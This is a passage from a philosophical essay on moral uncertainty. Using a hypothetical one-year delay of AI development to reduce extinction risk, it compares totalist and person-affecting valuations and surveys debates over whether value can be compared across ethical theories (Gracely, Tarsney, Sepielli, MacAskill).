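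Barnett doubts that a delay would lower the risk much. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and he expects the same of AI. The comparison is plausible for ordinary failures, but it helps less with a failure that kills everyone, since nobody would be left to learn from it. A totalist would oppose the delay in the example only if it lowered the risk by less than 1 in 81,000, and that is hard to establish from the history of other technologies.

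The upper limit depends on what we count as part of a living person's welfare. Häggström objects that Bostrom's model measures almost nothing except how long and how well people live, although many people also care about what happens after their deaths. He expects that an average person would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people may answer such a question without taking the long life seriously. But his general point is sound, because if welfare includes the satisfaction of people's preferences, extinction does further harm to present people who want humanity to continue.

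A preference for humanity's survival changes the result only if it is strong. If every living person valued humanity's survival as much as 1,400 further years of their own life, the limit for a one-year delay would fall by half, from 0.78 to 0.39 percentage points. For a reduction of 0.1 points to be worth the delay, each person would have to value humanity's survival as much as about 9,450 years of their own life. Few people seem to care that much, but someone who doubted that extra centuries are worth anything like 1,400 ordinary years could also reach a similar result.

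### If AI systems carry on after us

The totalist figure rests on the assumption that extinction would end everything of value. A large asteroid impact would do that, but Barnett argues that AI might not. AI systems capable of destroying humanity would presumably still exist afterwards, and they might build a civilisation and spread through space. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but Bostrom's concern in 2003 was the future of intelligent life originating on Earth, and that future could still come about without us. Barnett then weighs the deaths in such a disaster against the lives that faster medical progress could save, and objects to settling the matter by putting astronomically large numbers on one side.

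Some of his critics reply that AI systems would lack consciousness, so that their civilisation would have no welfare in it. Barnett thinks this assumes, without justification, that biological matter has a special quality which computers cannot reproduce. Nobody has to settle that question to see how his argument affects the example. Let v be the value that we should expect from the future after an AI catastrophe, as a share of the value of humanity's future. If AI successors are as likely to match that future as to produce nothing of value, v is 50%. Preventing extinction then gains only 1 − v of the later life-years, and the stake ratio becomes

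R = 92.6 × (1 − v) − 1.

The person-affecting stake stays where it was, since the successors are not among the people alive now.

| Share of value realised by AI successors (v) | Stake ratio | Credence in totalism needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 45 | 2.2% |
| 90% | 8 | 11% |
| 99% | below 0 | totalism opposes the delay |

A totalist who expects AI successors to do half as well as humanity still has a strong reason to favor the delay. But at a v of about 99%, the gain for later generations no longer outweighs the deaths of present people, and even a totalist would oppose the delay. This is because the totalist now expects much less harm from extinction, while the comparison between the two theories stays the same.

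For v to be so high, the values of the two futures would have to be almost exactly equal, as Denkenberger pointed out in a reply to Barnett. He put the largest allowable difference at less than one part in a billion. The right margin depends on the size of the future. In the example, a difference of 1.1% is enough to matter, but if the future is a century of the settled supercluster, the values would have to match to within about one part in 130 billion.

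Someone who has no idea which future would be better could still put v close to 100%, because v is an expected value and great uncertainty in both directions could average out. But it would have to average out very precisely, and not knowing which future is better gives us no reason to expect that. If v came out above 100%, then under totalism human survival itself would be a loss for later generations, and the totalist case against the delay would be even stronger.

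Others replied with reasons to expect a lower v. Tremlett noted that people could use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before AI systems could maintain themselves. The power stations would then fail and the systems would stop. If one in ten extinction scenarios were like this, v would be at most 90% and the ratio at least 8, unless the successors in the remaining scenarios did better than humanity would have done. Richardson doubted that AI minds would resemble ours closely enough to build anything like a civilisation. They might have only brief episodes of experience, or experience mainly pain. A future dominated by suffering would make v negative and the totalist stake larger than in the original example.

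Barnett answered Denkenberger with a different argument, which does not require AI successors to be as good as humans. Preventing a takeover now may only postpone it. If humans will eventually lose control anyway, the delay adds only the period of human control in between, which he expects to be very short on an astronomical timescale. In the example, with 7 billion people alive at a time, that period would have to last about 10,800 years for a 0.1-point increase in the chance of having it to outweigh the net loss to present people, even if the AI future had no value. A delay that secured only a few more centuries of human control would therefore fail the totalist test too.

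Denkenberger replied that this requires near certainty that humans will lose control. He thinks the probability is high, but that the stakes would remain astronomical even at 99% or 99.9999999%. In the example's modest future, 99% is enough to support Barnett, because the expected gain for later generations falls from 7,000 billion life-years to 70 billion, slightly less than the 76 billion that present people lose. In the larger future, Denkenberger is right even at 99.9999999%, because a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping a single century of the settled supercluster would still leave a stake ratio of about 130.

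## Gracely's question: can the two views be compared at all?

Better estimates of the deaths or of the fall in risk would change the stake ratio of 92 for the one-year delay. But some philosophers think no ratio could be right, because amounts of value on different moral theories can't be compared. Edward Gracely (1996) defended this position in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*, using totalism and a person-affecting view as his example.

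In the choice between Safe and Risky, Gracely's question is how the loss of future generations, as totalism values it, compares with the loss of five weeks of everyone's life, as the person-affecting view values it. Within each theory, we can compare the losses that theory recognises. But Gracely thinks his question has no answer, because there is no scale of wrongness outside the theories on which to measure both losses.

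He accepts that the question looks sensible, because avoiding an action seems prudent if the most plausible ethical system modestly supports it and a less plausible one strongly condemns it. But he argues that different systems rest on fundamentally different views of ethics, which makes any comparison between modest support in one and strong condemnation in the other "intrinsically invalid". Gracely concludes that we should act on the most defensible system. Someone with 98% credence in the person-affecting view would then choose Risky, however many people the future might contain. This brings back the problems of following one's favourite theory, but Gracely could reply that a crude rule is better than a meaningless calculation.

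### Why the unit looks arbitrary

MacAskill and colleagues give a more general argument for the same conclusion, and credit the argument to a 2015 paper by Ittay Nissan-Rozen. It begins with what it means for two differences in value to be equal, which is usually explained with gambles. Suppose that, on some theory, ten extra years for Ada are as good as an even chance of twenty years or none. On that theory, the step from none to ten is then as large as the step from ten to twenty. If a theory's ranking of gambles meets a few conditions formulated by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the better gamble always has the higher expected value. We choose the zero point and the unit by convention, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

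Multiplying every presentist value by seven therefore changes no ranking of gambles. If the ranking is all there is to presentism, the multiplied version is the same theory in different units, and it makes no sense to ask whether a year of Ada's life is worth more on presentism than on totalism. To compare the units, we would need a gamble across the theories, such as a coin toss that decided both which theory was true and whether Ada gained a year. MacAskill and colleagues, discussing such gambles in another context, point out that the objective chance of a moral theory being true is either 0 or 1.

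MacAskill and colleagues reply that the argument would also rule out comparisons that seem meaningful. For example, Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong, and now thinks it is outrageous. A sceptic could say that only the place of theft in her ranking of wrongs has changed. They answer that ranks alone would not explain why it seems sensible to give up a small benefit to avoid what may be a serious wrong.

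Laura's case may not be enough to show that the two views can be compared, though. Her other moral beliefs have presumably stayed the same, so she can compare theft with lying or assault. Similarly, nobody disputes that extinction is far worse relative to one present person's death on totalism than on presentism. The dispute is over whether that death is equally bad on both views.

MacAskill and colleagues also reply that a theory contains more than a ranking, because it explains why some outcomes are better than others. They use this to support their universal scale. More modestly, the same idea could be used to look for a measure inside the theories themselves, which would answer Gracely without any outside scale.

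### Clara and the value of beauty

Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, takes this approach. His example is close to the Stanford Encyclopedia's case of welfare and beauty. Clara is certain that morality is about producing good consequences, but on her first theory only pleasure is good in itself, while on her second beauty is too. Tarsney calls a unit of pleasure a hedon, and defines an aestheton as the amount of beauty worth one hedon on the second theory. If p is Clara's credence in the first theory, the expected value of an option O is

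EV(O) = hedons(O) + (1 − p) × aesthetons(O).

Pleasure counts in full because it has the same value whichever theory is true, while beauty counts in proportion to her credence that it has value. If p is 60%, beauty gets a weight of 40%, so an evening with 5 hedons and 10 aesthetons has an expected value of 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 9 and is better than an evening with 8 hedons and no beauty.

We can adapt the formula for someone divided between presentism and totalism, with c as her credence in totalism:

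EV(O) = life-years of present people + c × life-years of future people.

In the extinction case, the expected gain from choosing Safe is −7 million + c × 700 million lifetimes, so the threshold is again 1%.

The formula gives present people's welfare a weight of 1 because of the agreement premise, under which that welfare is worth 1 on each theory. If it were worth k on presentism, the weight would be c + k(1 − c). If k is 7 and c is 2%, the weight is 6.88, and Safe is worse by 34 million lifetimes instead of better by 7 million.

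Tarsney's weight of 1 depends on his stipulation that Clara has no doubts about the value of pleasure and that her two theories give exactly the same grounds for it. It is less clear that totalism and person-affecting views share their grounds for valuing a year of life. A totalist may think a year of Ada's life is good because it adds to the welfare in the world, while someone with a person-affecting view may think it is good because it is good for Ada. They would then disagree about why the year has value, and we could not use Clara's case to decide whether it has the same value on both views. But a totalist can also hold that Ada's year matters for Ada's sake, and that the same goes for people who do not exist yet. Someone torn between presentism and this kind of totalism is in much the same position as Clara.

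### When each view comes with its own metaethics

Tarsney himself describes an exception from metaethics, the study of what morality is and what its claims are about. Suppose Clara thinks that if moral facts are independent of anyone's attitudes, only pleasure is good. If there are no such facts, she thinks morality can only be about what people value, which includes pleasure, beauty and friendship. Pleasure is good either way, but there is no obvious reason to think a unit of pleasure is worth the same in both cases.

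Totalism and person-affecting views could similarly rest on different accounts of what morality is. Someone might accept totalism if value is an objective feature of the world, but a person-affecting view if morality consists of what people can demand of one another, since people who never exist make no demands. Tarsney adds in a note that uncertainty about metaethics causes no trouble if it is independent of uncertainty about which theory is right.

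To see why, let q be someone's credence that value is objective, and suppose that everything matters m times as much if it is. Let c₁ be her credence in totalism if value is objective, and c₂ her credence in it otherwise. If totalism and presentism agree about present people within each metaethical view, the expected gain from Safe, in millions of lifetimes, is

q × m × (700c₁ − 7) + (1 − q) × (700c₂ − 7).

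When c₁ and c₂ are equal, the two brackets are equal too, and m doesn't affect which option is better. Even if the credences differ, Safe has the higher expected value for every m as long as both are above 1%, so the exception matters only when one of them falls below 1%. In the extreme case, someone is certain of totalism on one metaethical view and of presentism on the other. Her choice then depends on m, which Tarsney's method doesn't determine.

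Most people's views about metaethics probably do not settle population ethics so completely, but the argument for swamping is supposed to work even for someone who thinks totalism is almost certainly false. A person with 2% credence in totalism overall could easily have less than 1% credence in it conditional on one of the metaethical views. MacAskill and colleagues similarly concede, about their own scale, that theories tied to different views of what value is may be incomparable.

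### Does the shared unit assume the comparison?

MacAskill and colleagues also think that Tarsney assumes what he should explain. They consider a person with some credence in each of three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth the same as a unit of knowledge. On the second, a unit of knowledge is worth the same as a unit of beauty. On the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each good has the same value on both theories that include it, the first two theories together imply that a unit of beauty is worth one unit of pleasure, which contradicts the third.

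Tarsney avoids the contradiction by holding that a good has the same value on two theories only if other things are equal. If they are not, a person is irrational unless she has a belief that explains why the good is worth more on one theory. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this begs the question, because sceptics deny that anyone needs beliefs about how theories compare. An account of comparisons should explain why they hold, and showing that the sceptic's position is no better justified would not do that.

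The contradiction does not arise for totalism, presentism and necessitarianism, since each gives a year equal weight for everyone it counts. The charge of begging the question still applies, because Clara's belief that pleasure has the same value on both theories is already a comparison between them. But Tarsney aims only to show that some comparisons can be made in a reasonable, non-arbitrary way, and he grants that he has not proved this way to be rationally required. If he is right, Gracely's general rejection of comparison fails. Still, his argument gives someone who doubts the common unit for totalism and presentism no independent reason to accept it.

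Tarsney also argues that even if some theories can't be compared, others still can. He groups theories into comparability classes, whose members have enough in common to be compared, and suggests that we might pick the most likely class and then weigh the theories within it. Suppose someone has 40% credence in a theory of absolute duties, 35% in presentism and 25% in totalism. If she follows the most likely theory, she acts on absolute duties. If she first picks the most likely class, she chooses the one containing the two welfare theories, which together have 60%. Totalism has about 42% of the credence within that class, which is enough to favour Safe by a wide margin if the two theories share a unit.

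### Comparisons that depend on the person

In *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, Aboodi (2022) argues that the source of a person's uncertainty helps determine whether a common unit is justified. In one of his cases, a man wondering whether to eat fish finds two authorities who recommend different value functions, and he has no reason to think that their units match. Inti faces the same question, but her uncertainty comes from her own conflicting intuitions about animal suffering. She assigns −1 to the frustration of not eating the fish on both hypotheses, and values eating it at 1 if the suffering is negligible and at −6 if it is not. If she gives the hypotheses equal credence, eating the fish has an expected value of −2.5, which is lower than −1, so she should avoid it. The unit is common to both hypotheses because she used it to construct them.

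A person who is drawn to both totalism and presentism could do the same, holding the value of a year of her own life fixed while she considers whether future people count. This is harder for someone who has credence in totalism only because respected philosophers accept it. That complicates the argument about extinction, because Greaves and Ord defend a minimum credence of about 1% by appealing to how unsettled the subject is. If that 1% rests mainly on expert disagreement, Aboodi gives us reason to doubt that it comes with a common unit for comparing the two views.

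Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, asks what makes a comparison of value across theories hold. His answer is constructivism, the view that these comparisons depend on the people who are uncertain. They result from ideal deliberation about what one ought to do given one's uncertainty, and epistemic norms (standards for forming and revising beliefs) govern this deliberation. He offers this account to make sense of comparisons like Gracely's, between totalist reasons to create people and person-affecting reasons to benefit those who already exist, without assuming that a scale of value exists independently of those making the comparison.

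One such norm is conservatism, the principle that we should revise our beliefs no more than we have to. It seems to favour the common unit. If a presentist starts to take totalism seriously, the smallest change is to add some value for future people and leave the value of present people alone. Likewise, a totalist who starts to doubt whether future people count can leave the value of present people as it was. The stake ratio in the extinction case would be 99 for both, though someone with different starting beliefs might reach another number.

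But conservatism may presuppose the comparison it is meant to provide. A convinced presentist makes the same choices whether a present year is worth 1 or 7, so she cannot determine which number to use by keeping her earlier judgements about choices. She would need a further belief about how much a present year matters, and a sceptic will deny that she has one.

We can also work backwards from the result of the deliberation. If it leaves someone with 10% credence in totalism indifferent between Safe and Risky, her stake ratio is 9, which makes a present year worth 11 times as much on the person-affecting view as on totalism. MacAskill and colleagues object to accounts that ground comparisons in such verdicts, including Ross's and an earlier one by Riedener. In their example, Kate has 80% credence in common-sense views about spending her money and 20% in Peter Singer's view that she must give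 much of it to people in extreme poverty. Giving seems right, but only because we already think more is at stake on Singer's view.

Subjectivism allows even more freedom, because it permits many scales and holds that no norm selects one, much as ordinary decision theory lets people care as strongly as they like about music or food. A subjectivist can still require people to keep the same scale from one choice to the next. For example, one offer might gain 1 unit on totalism and lose 2 on presentism, while another loses 2 on totalism and gains 1 on presentism. Someone with equal credence in the two theories could accept the first by treating presentist units as small and the second by treating them as large. Together, the offers would leave her 1 unit worse off on both theories.

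### Ranges instead of a single ratio

The theories might also rule out some scales without determining a single one. Tarsney's example is Simone, who is divided between utilitarianism and a theory that gives the interests of badly off people twice the weight of other people's. If nothing explains the difference in weight, he suggests, the second theory still gives badly off people at least as much weight as utilitarianism does, and everyone else at most as much. Badly off people's interests are then worth between one and two times as much on the second theory as on utilitarianism, and Simone has a clear answer whenever the same option is best throughout that range.

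These conditions constrain presentism much less. They would require it to give present people at least as much weight as totalism does, and future people no more than totalism does. But presentism gives future people no weight, and scaling it up leaves that weight at zero, so the conditions set no upper limit on the value of a present year. The stake ratio in the extinction case could therefore be anywhere from 99 down to almost zero, and any lower bound would have to come from somewhere else.

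Carr (2022), in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, calls the search for a shared unit the easy problem and is optimistic about solving it. The hard problem is how to handle theories that only rank options or leave some values imprecise. Presentism and necessitarianism raise only the easy problem because they have precise formulas, but other person-affecting views lack such formulas and raise the hard one. For example, one way to stay neutral about making happy people, without the contradiction that Broome found, is to say that a world with an extra happy person is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the world without them.

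Carr represents an imprecise theory with a set of value functions. Suppose that, on a person-affecting view of this kind, a future lifetime could be worth anything from −0.1 to 0.1 of a present one. The value of choosing Safe on that view then ranges from −77 million to +63 million lifetimes. One rule Carr considers, from the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits an option if it has the highest expected value on at least one of the functions. Under this rule, Safe is always permissible, and Risky is also permissible unless credence in totalism is above 10%. If the range ran from −1 to 1, ruling out Risky would require a credence in totalism of just over 50%. So a small credence in totalism may not settle the choice, even when both views give a present person's lifetime the same value.

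Shared grounds still help when values are imprecise. Suppose that a present lifetime could be worth either 1 unit or 3 on both totalism and presentism. Carr argues that if two theories value something for the same reasons, making its value precise on one theory constrains its value on the other. The stake ratio then stays at 99. If the reasons are unrelated, we could combine a value of 3 on presentism with a value of 1 on totalism, and the ratio would fall to 33.

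On Gracely's view, the ratio of 92 for the one-year delay has no meaning, and someone with 2% credence in totalism and 98% in the person-affecting view should oppose the delay. If the two views value present people on the same grounds, as Tarsney requires, the ratio is fixed at 92 and she should favour the delay. A universal scale would also fix the ratio, though perhaps at another number. On constructivism and subjectivism, the ratio depends on the person. With 2% credence in totalism, she should favour the delay only if her ratio is above 49, which means a year of a present person's life must be worth less than about 1.9 times as much to her on the person-affecting view as on totalism. With 20% credence, her ratio only has to be above 4, so the year could be worth up to about 23 times as much.

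## Annie and Betty: when two theories agree in more than one place

Tarsney's method requires us to know why each theory values a year of life, and for totalism and person-affecting views that is in dispute. An older proposal uses only the values each theory assigns. *Rejecting ethical deflationism* (Ross 2006) is about whether we should act on theories such as nihilism, on which no action is better than any other. Ross argues that this depends on how probable a theory is and on its disparity, the difference between the value of its best option and the average value of the others. Comparing disparities across theories requires a common unit. To get one, Ross suggests finding two options whose difference in value we know to be the same on both theories.

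He does not explain how we would know this. Sepielli (2009), in *What to do when you don't know what to do*, proposed a method that amounts to a test. Take three options A, B and C, and suppose that

(V₁(A) − V₁(B)) / (V₁(B) − V₁(C)) = (V₂(A) − V₂(B)) / (V₂(B) − V₂(C)).

Then we set

V₁(A) − V₁(B) = V₂(A) − V₂(B).

For example, if the step from B to A is three times as large as the step from C to B on both theories, we treat the step from B to A as equally large on both. The matched options form what Sepielli calls a background ranking, which we then use to measure everything the theories disagree about.

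The test has an advantage against sceptics like Gracely. Ratios between differences in value do not depend on a theory's unit, so even someone who thinks a theory is only a ranking of gambles can check whether two theories' ratios match. But matching ratios do not by themselves show that the differences are equal. Two maps can both show a village halfway between two towns, even if an inch covers one mile on the first and ten miles on the second.

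### Nine more years

MacAskill and colleagues show that the test contradicts itself. Their example compares utilitarianism with prioritarianism, the view that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off the recipient is. They measure a person's welfare by the number of years she lives, and they represent prioritarianism by taking the square root of each person's welfare before adding up. Annie and Betty each need a drug that would give them nine more years.

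If Annie and Betty are both 16, saving either one extends her life from 16 years to 25. That is a gain of 9 on utilitarianism and of √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism. On both theories, saving Betty as well as Annie adds as much as saving Annie alone, so the ratio in the test is 1 for both. The test therefore makes one prioritarian unit equal to nine utilitarian units.

If both are 64, the ratio is again 1 on both theories, but the prioritarian gain is smaller.

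| Age of Annie and Betty | Utilitarian gain per person saved | Prioritarian gain per person saved | Utilitarian units per prioritarian unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 64 | 9 | 0.54 | 16.5 |

(MacAskill and colleagues round 0.54 to 0.5 and get 18.) The theories are the same in both rows, so one prioritarian unit cannot be worth both amounts.

The discrepancy is large enough to change a decision. Suppose someone with equal credence in the two theories can give either 9 more years to a 16-year-old or 12 more years to a 64-year-old. Helping the 64-year-old is better by 3 units on utilitarianism, while helping the 16-year-old is better by about 0.28 units on prioritarianism. At nine utilitarian units to one prioritarian unit, the prioritarian difference is worth 2.5 utilitarian units, which is less than 3, so she should help the 64-year-old. At 16.5 to one it is worth 4.7, so she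 should help the 16-year-old instead.

In his dissertation, *'Along an imperfectly-lighted path'* (2010), Sepielli gave up the proposal because of this problem. Rescuing it by matching the theories at only one of the two ages would require a reason to choose that age, and prioritarianism's ranking of options doesn't provide one. As MacAskill and colleagues point out, prioritarianism could be utilitarianism with extra concern for the worse off, or utilitarianism with less concern for the better off. Matching at 64 gives the first version and matching at 16 gives the second, but both rank all options in the same way.

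MacAskill and colleagues would divide credence among the versions. They think we should give very little to one on which a year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country is worth a million times what it is worth on utilitarianism, and much more to one on which it is worth about the same. If the person above divides her credence in prioritarianism equally between the two scales in the table, one prioritarian unit is worth 12.8 utilitarian units on average, and she should help the 16-year-old. But this answer depends on her judgement about which versions are credible, and the test was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

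### A cup of tea

We could instead choose a single comparison in advance and use it for every theory. Sepielli briefly suggests that paradigm cases of acceptable and heinous actions might define a unit of moral value, much as a metal cylinder kept in France used to define the kilogram. The unit might be the difference in moral value between listening to music and killing for fun. MacAskill and colleagues object that moral theories disagree too much for this to work. An egoist, who thinks that only her own interests matter, would judge the size of that difference very differently from a utilitarian.

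They then consider a choice that affects only the person making it, such as whether to have a cup of tea or carry on writing. Perhaps every theory could give the difference between these options the same value. Suppose the tea would add one unit to the drinker's welfare. On totalism, the world is better by 1, however many people it contains. On the average view, it is better by 1/n, where n is the size of the population. If the tea has the same value on both theories in a world of n people, one unit on the average view is worth n totalist units.

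We therefore have to pick a population size, and the verdict can depend on which we pick. In Greaves and Ord's illustration, totalism favours 16 people at welfare 25 over 4 people at welfare 50 by 200 units, and the average view favours the 4 people by 25 of its own units. If we match the theories in a world of 4 people, those 25 units are worth 100 totalist units, and someone with equal credence in the theories should prefer the larger population. If we match them in a world of 16 people, the 25 units are worth 400, and she should prefer the smaller one. Both population sizes come from the example, so we can't dismiss either as far-fetched.

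An extreme choice of population largely determines which theory prevails. MacAskill and colleagues note that if we match the theories in a world with one inhabitant, totalism prevails in almost every real decision about population, while if we match them in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view does.

### Choices that affect only present people

Totalism and presentism avoid this problem as long as both simply add up welfare. An extra year for Annie is worth 1 on both theories whether she is 16 or 64, and whether she shares the world with four people or eight billion. If we start with a version of presentism in which every value is multiplied by seven, we divide by seven whichever match we use. The same is true of necessitarianism. The stake ratio of 92 for the one-year delay therefore doesn't depend on whose year of life we use as the unit.

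However, Sepielli's test allows any three options, including ones that affect future people. For example, we might have the option to build no clinics, one or two, where each clinic would give present people one more year of life and future people ten more. Each clinic adds 11 years on totalism and 1 year on presentism, so the ratio of the second clinic's value to the first's is 1 on both theories, and the options pass the test. One presentist year would then be worth 11 totalist years, and the stake ratio for the delay would fall from 92 to about 8.

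One reply is that the theories do not really agree about the clinics, because most of what the clinics do has no value on presentism. That seems right, but it relies on what the theories value, as Tarsney's method does, and we could not infer it from the ratios alone. Once we accept present people's welfare as the common ground, we can use any part of it to set the scale.

### Extra years in a long life

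The scale would also stop being consistent if a year counted equally for everyone on one theory but not on the other. In the one-year delay, a further 1,400 years are worth exactly 35 times as much as a further 40. Bostrom thinks that most people may not value their lives in this way. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them immediately on tails, even with $10,000 or a bonus year added to the prize. In one variant of his timing model, he values a life by

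u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ),

where x is the number of life-years, after adjustments for their quality and for how far in the future they come. The parameter γ sets how quickly extra years lose value. At 0 they never do, and at 0.5 the value of a life grows with the square root of its length. Bostrom takes 0.26 from research in health economics and also tries 0.15 and 0.35, so all his curves are gentler than the one in the case of Annie and Betty.

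With such a curve, launching risks highly valued years to gain years that are each worth less. Immediate launch is therefore best in fewer cases, and the best delays are longer. If we apply the curve to Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe falls from 97% to about 93%. He finds broadly similar delays with an exponential curve, although that curve can justify much more caution when the possible gain is very large.

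Bostrom separates priority for the worse off from the size of the benefit, and explains the difference with money. A hundred dollars usually does a poor person more good than a rich one. But even if it would do both the same good, because the rich person has run out of cash and needs a taxi home, a prioritarian thinks the poor person has the stronger claim. Similarly, an extra year of life might do more good for someone whose life would otherwise be short, and the same amount of good might also matter more because that person is worse off.

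He argues that this kind of priority generally favours an earlier launch. People who are poor, old or sick tend to have less to lose from a catastrophe, and the old and sick are less able to wait for safer technology. But the effect depends on what makes someone badly off. Defining it as having few years left gives more weight to the old and shortens the best delay, whereas defining it as having lived only a few years so far gives more weight to the young, who are better able to wait.

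Bostrom rejects the second of these measures with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that having lived fewer years is enough to give the child the stronger claim.

A different measure, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" stance, gives little value to life beyond about seventy, which makes the best delay significantly longer. He suspects its appeal comes from the illness and loneliness that often accompany old age now, which the new medicine might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

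### Matching a straight line to a curve

Someone might combine a totalism on which every year counts equally with a person-affecting view on which later years count for less. To put them on one scale, we have to choose a length of life, such as 40 years or 1,400, at which one more year is worth the same on both. If the value of a life on the person-affecting view grows with the square root of its length, an extra year at 40 is worth about 6 times as much as an extra year at 1,400. If it grows with the logarithm, the ratio is 35, and with Bostrom's value of 0.26 it is about 2.5. Choosing 1,400 years instead of 40 multiplies the person-affecting stake in every choice by this ratio.

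The one-year delay shows how much this matters. In expectation, it causes 54 million more deaths among people alive today than it prevents. For simplicity, suppose that everyone is now 40, so each of these deaths replaces a life of 1,440 years with one of 40. The totalist stake stays at 6,924 billion life-years. The table gives the loss from each death on the person-affecting view, in totalist life-years, and the resulting stake ratio.

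| Value of a life grows with | Loss per death, matched at 40 | Loss per death, matched at 1,400 | Stake ratio, matched at 40 | Stake ratio, matched at 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its length | 1,400 | 1,400 | 92 | 92 |
| Bostrom's curve (γ = 0.26) | 712 | 1,796 | 180 | 71 |
| Its square root | 400 | 2,366 | 321 | 54 |
| Its logarithm | 143 | 5,017 | 895 | 26 |

When we match the theories at 40, a year in the distant future is worth less than a totalist year, and less is at stake in the delay on the person-affecting view. When we match them at 1,400, the distant years are worth almost as much as totalist years, and all the earlier ones are worth more. Someone with 2% credence in totalism needs a stake ratio above 49 to favour the delay. With Bostrom's curve or the square root, she should favour it wherever we match the theories. With the logarithm, her choice depends on where we match them.

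The full cup stance widens the gap further. If each year after seventy were worth 1% of an earlier one, the stake ratio would be about 2,900 with a match at 40, but 29 with a match at 1,400.

There is some reason to prefer the match at 40, because nobody has lived for 1,400 years and our sense of what a year is worth comes from lives of ordinary length. MacAskill and colleagues also use a typical person alive today when they judge which versions of prioritarianism are credible. Matching at 40 would raise the stake ratio above 92 on all three curves.

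If someone is unsure where to match the theories and divides her credence in the logarithmic view equally between the two matches, the average loss per death is 2,580 life-years and the stake ratio is about 50. That is much closer to 26 than to 895, because the version with more at stake contributes most of the average loss.

### When totalism has the same curve

The ambiguity disappears if both theories use the same curve, because every choice that affects only present people then gives the same scale again. We should expect the theories to share a curve if it describes how much good extra years do for the person who lives them, since totalism adds up welfare, whatever welfare consists of. If Ada's thousandth year does her less good than her thirtieth, it adds less to the total on totalism too.

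The stake ratio would then have a single value, but it would be higher than 92. With the square root, each future life of 100 years is worth 10 units, so the 70 billion future lives that the delay saves in expectation are worth 700 billion. The 54 million deaths are a loss of 31.6 units each, or 1.7 billion in all, so the stake ratio is about 409. With Bostrom's curve, it is about 193. The ratios are higher because future people in the example live for only 100 years each, while much of what present people stand to lose is later centuries of life, which are worth less.

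This solution does not work for every reason to use a curve. Bostrom notes that his curve can also represent aversion to risk. A person might refuse to gamble with her life even if she thinks her later years would do her as much good as her earlier ones, and a totalist need not share her caution. Priority for the worse off raises the same difficulty. Someone might think that present people have claims on one another that are stronger when a person is worse off, while also giving some credence to a totalism that simply adds up welfare. Her two theories agree about how much good nine more years would do Annie at 16 or at 64, but not about how much that good matters. She can make an extra year equally valuable on both theories at only one length of life.

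## Sophie's change of view: could present people matter more on a person-affecting view?

A person-affecting view could count all of a living person's years equally and still give each year more value than totalism does. The version of presentism that multiplies every value by seven does this. MacAskill and colleagues argue that a theory and its multiplied version can be different theories even though they rank all options alike, and that someone can have reasons to believe one rather than the other. Their main example is a woman called Sophie.

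Sophie at first believes that everyone's welfare has value, and that her relationships with her family and friends give their welfare extra value. She then comes to believe that all human welfare is equally valuable, which she could do for one of two reasons. She might decide that relationships add no value, in which case her family and friends matter less than she had thought. Or she might decide that she has a valuable relationship with every human being and should "be a brother to all", in which case strangers matter more than she had thought and her family and friends matter as much as before. MacAskill and colleagues call the first view Benthamite utilitarianism and the second kinship utilitarianism.

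Suppose that a unit of welfare originally counted for 10 in a relative or friend and for 1 in a stranger.

| | Relative or friend | Stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Sophie's original view | 10 | 1 |
| Benthamite utilitarianism | 1 | 1 |
| Kinship utilitarianism | 10 | 10 |

The last two views rank options the same way, but they can lead Sophie to act differently if she also takes a rival theory seriously. Suppose she has 20% credence in one of them and 80% in a theory on which only keeping promises matters. She could give strangers 10 units of welfare by breaking a promise, which is a loss of 5 units on the rival theory. With Benthamite utilitarianism, breaking the promise has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2, so she should keep it. With kinship utilitarianism, the strangers' gain is worth 100 units, so the expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 5 = 16 and she should break it.

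Kinship utilitarianism is an amplified version of Benthamite utilitarianism. This means that it has the same rankings and the same ratios between differences in value, but every difference is larger:

V₂(A) = k × V₁(A) + c for every option A, with k greater than 1.

In Sophie's case, k is 10 and c is 0.

### What sets the two views apart

MacAskill and colleagues point to several differences between the views besides the numbers. On Benthamite utilitarianism, saving a life is good only because it adds to human welfare. Kinship utilitarianism adds a second reason, the rescuer's relationship with the person saved. Killing someone therefore involves one wrong on the first view and two on the second, and they argue that two wrongs are worse than one. Another difference is that the Benthamite view keeps the value Sophie used to place on strangers, while the kinship view keeps the value she used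 to place on her family.

Different feelings would also be fitting in each case. Sophie would have reason to be disappointed if her family turned out to matter no more than she had thought strangers did, but she might feel a new connection with strangers if they turned out to matter as much as her family. Her evidence could also favour one view. For instance, if she finds it mysterious that a relationship could add value to anyone's welfare, she has a reason to prefer the Benthamite view.

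The same contrast arises for Ursula, who used to think that wrongful acts were ten times as bad as wrongful omissions and now thinks they are equally bad. If omissions are worse than she thought, she might be horrified at all the people she has let die. If acts are less bad than she thought, she might blame killers less.

Some of these differences may only be consequences of a difference in stakes, so a sceptic who denies that the stakes differ will also deny that Sophie should act or feel differently. MacAskill and colleagues admit that they have not yet shown which differences explain comparisons between theories and which merely follow from them. The reasons each view gives for saving a life depend less on this dispute, but counting them does not settle the amount of value, because two reasons could together be only as strong as one. Sophie's earlier beliefs supply the amounts, but someone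 who had never held the partial view would have to get them from somewhere else.

### A scale like the one for mass

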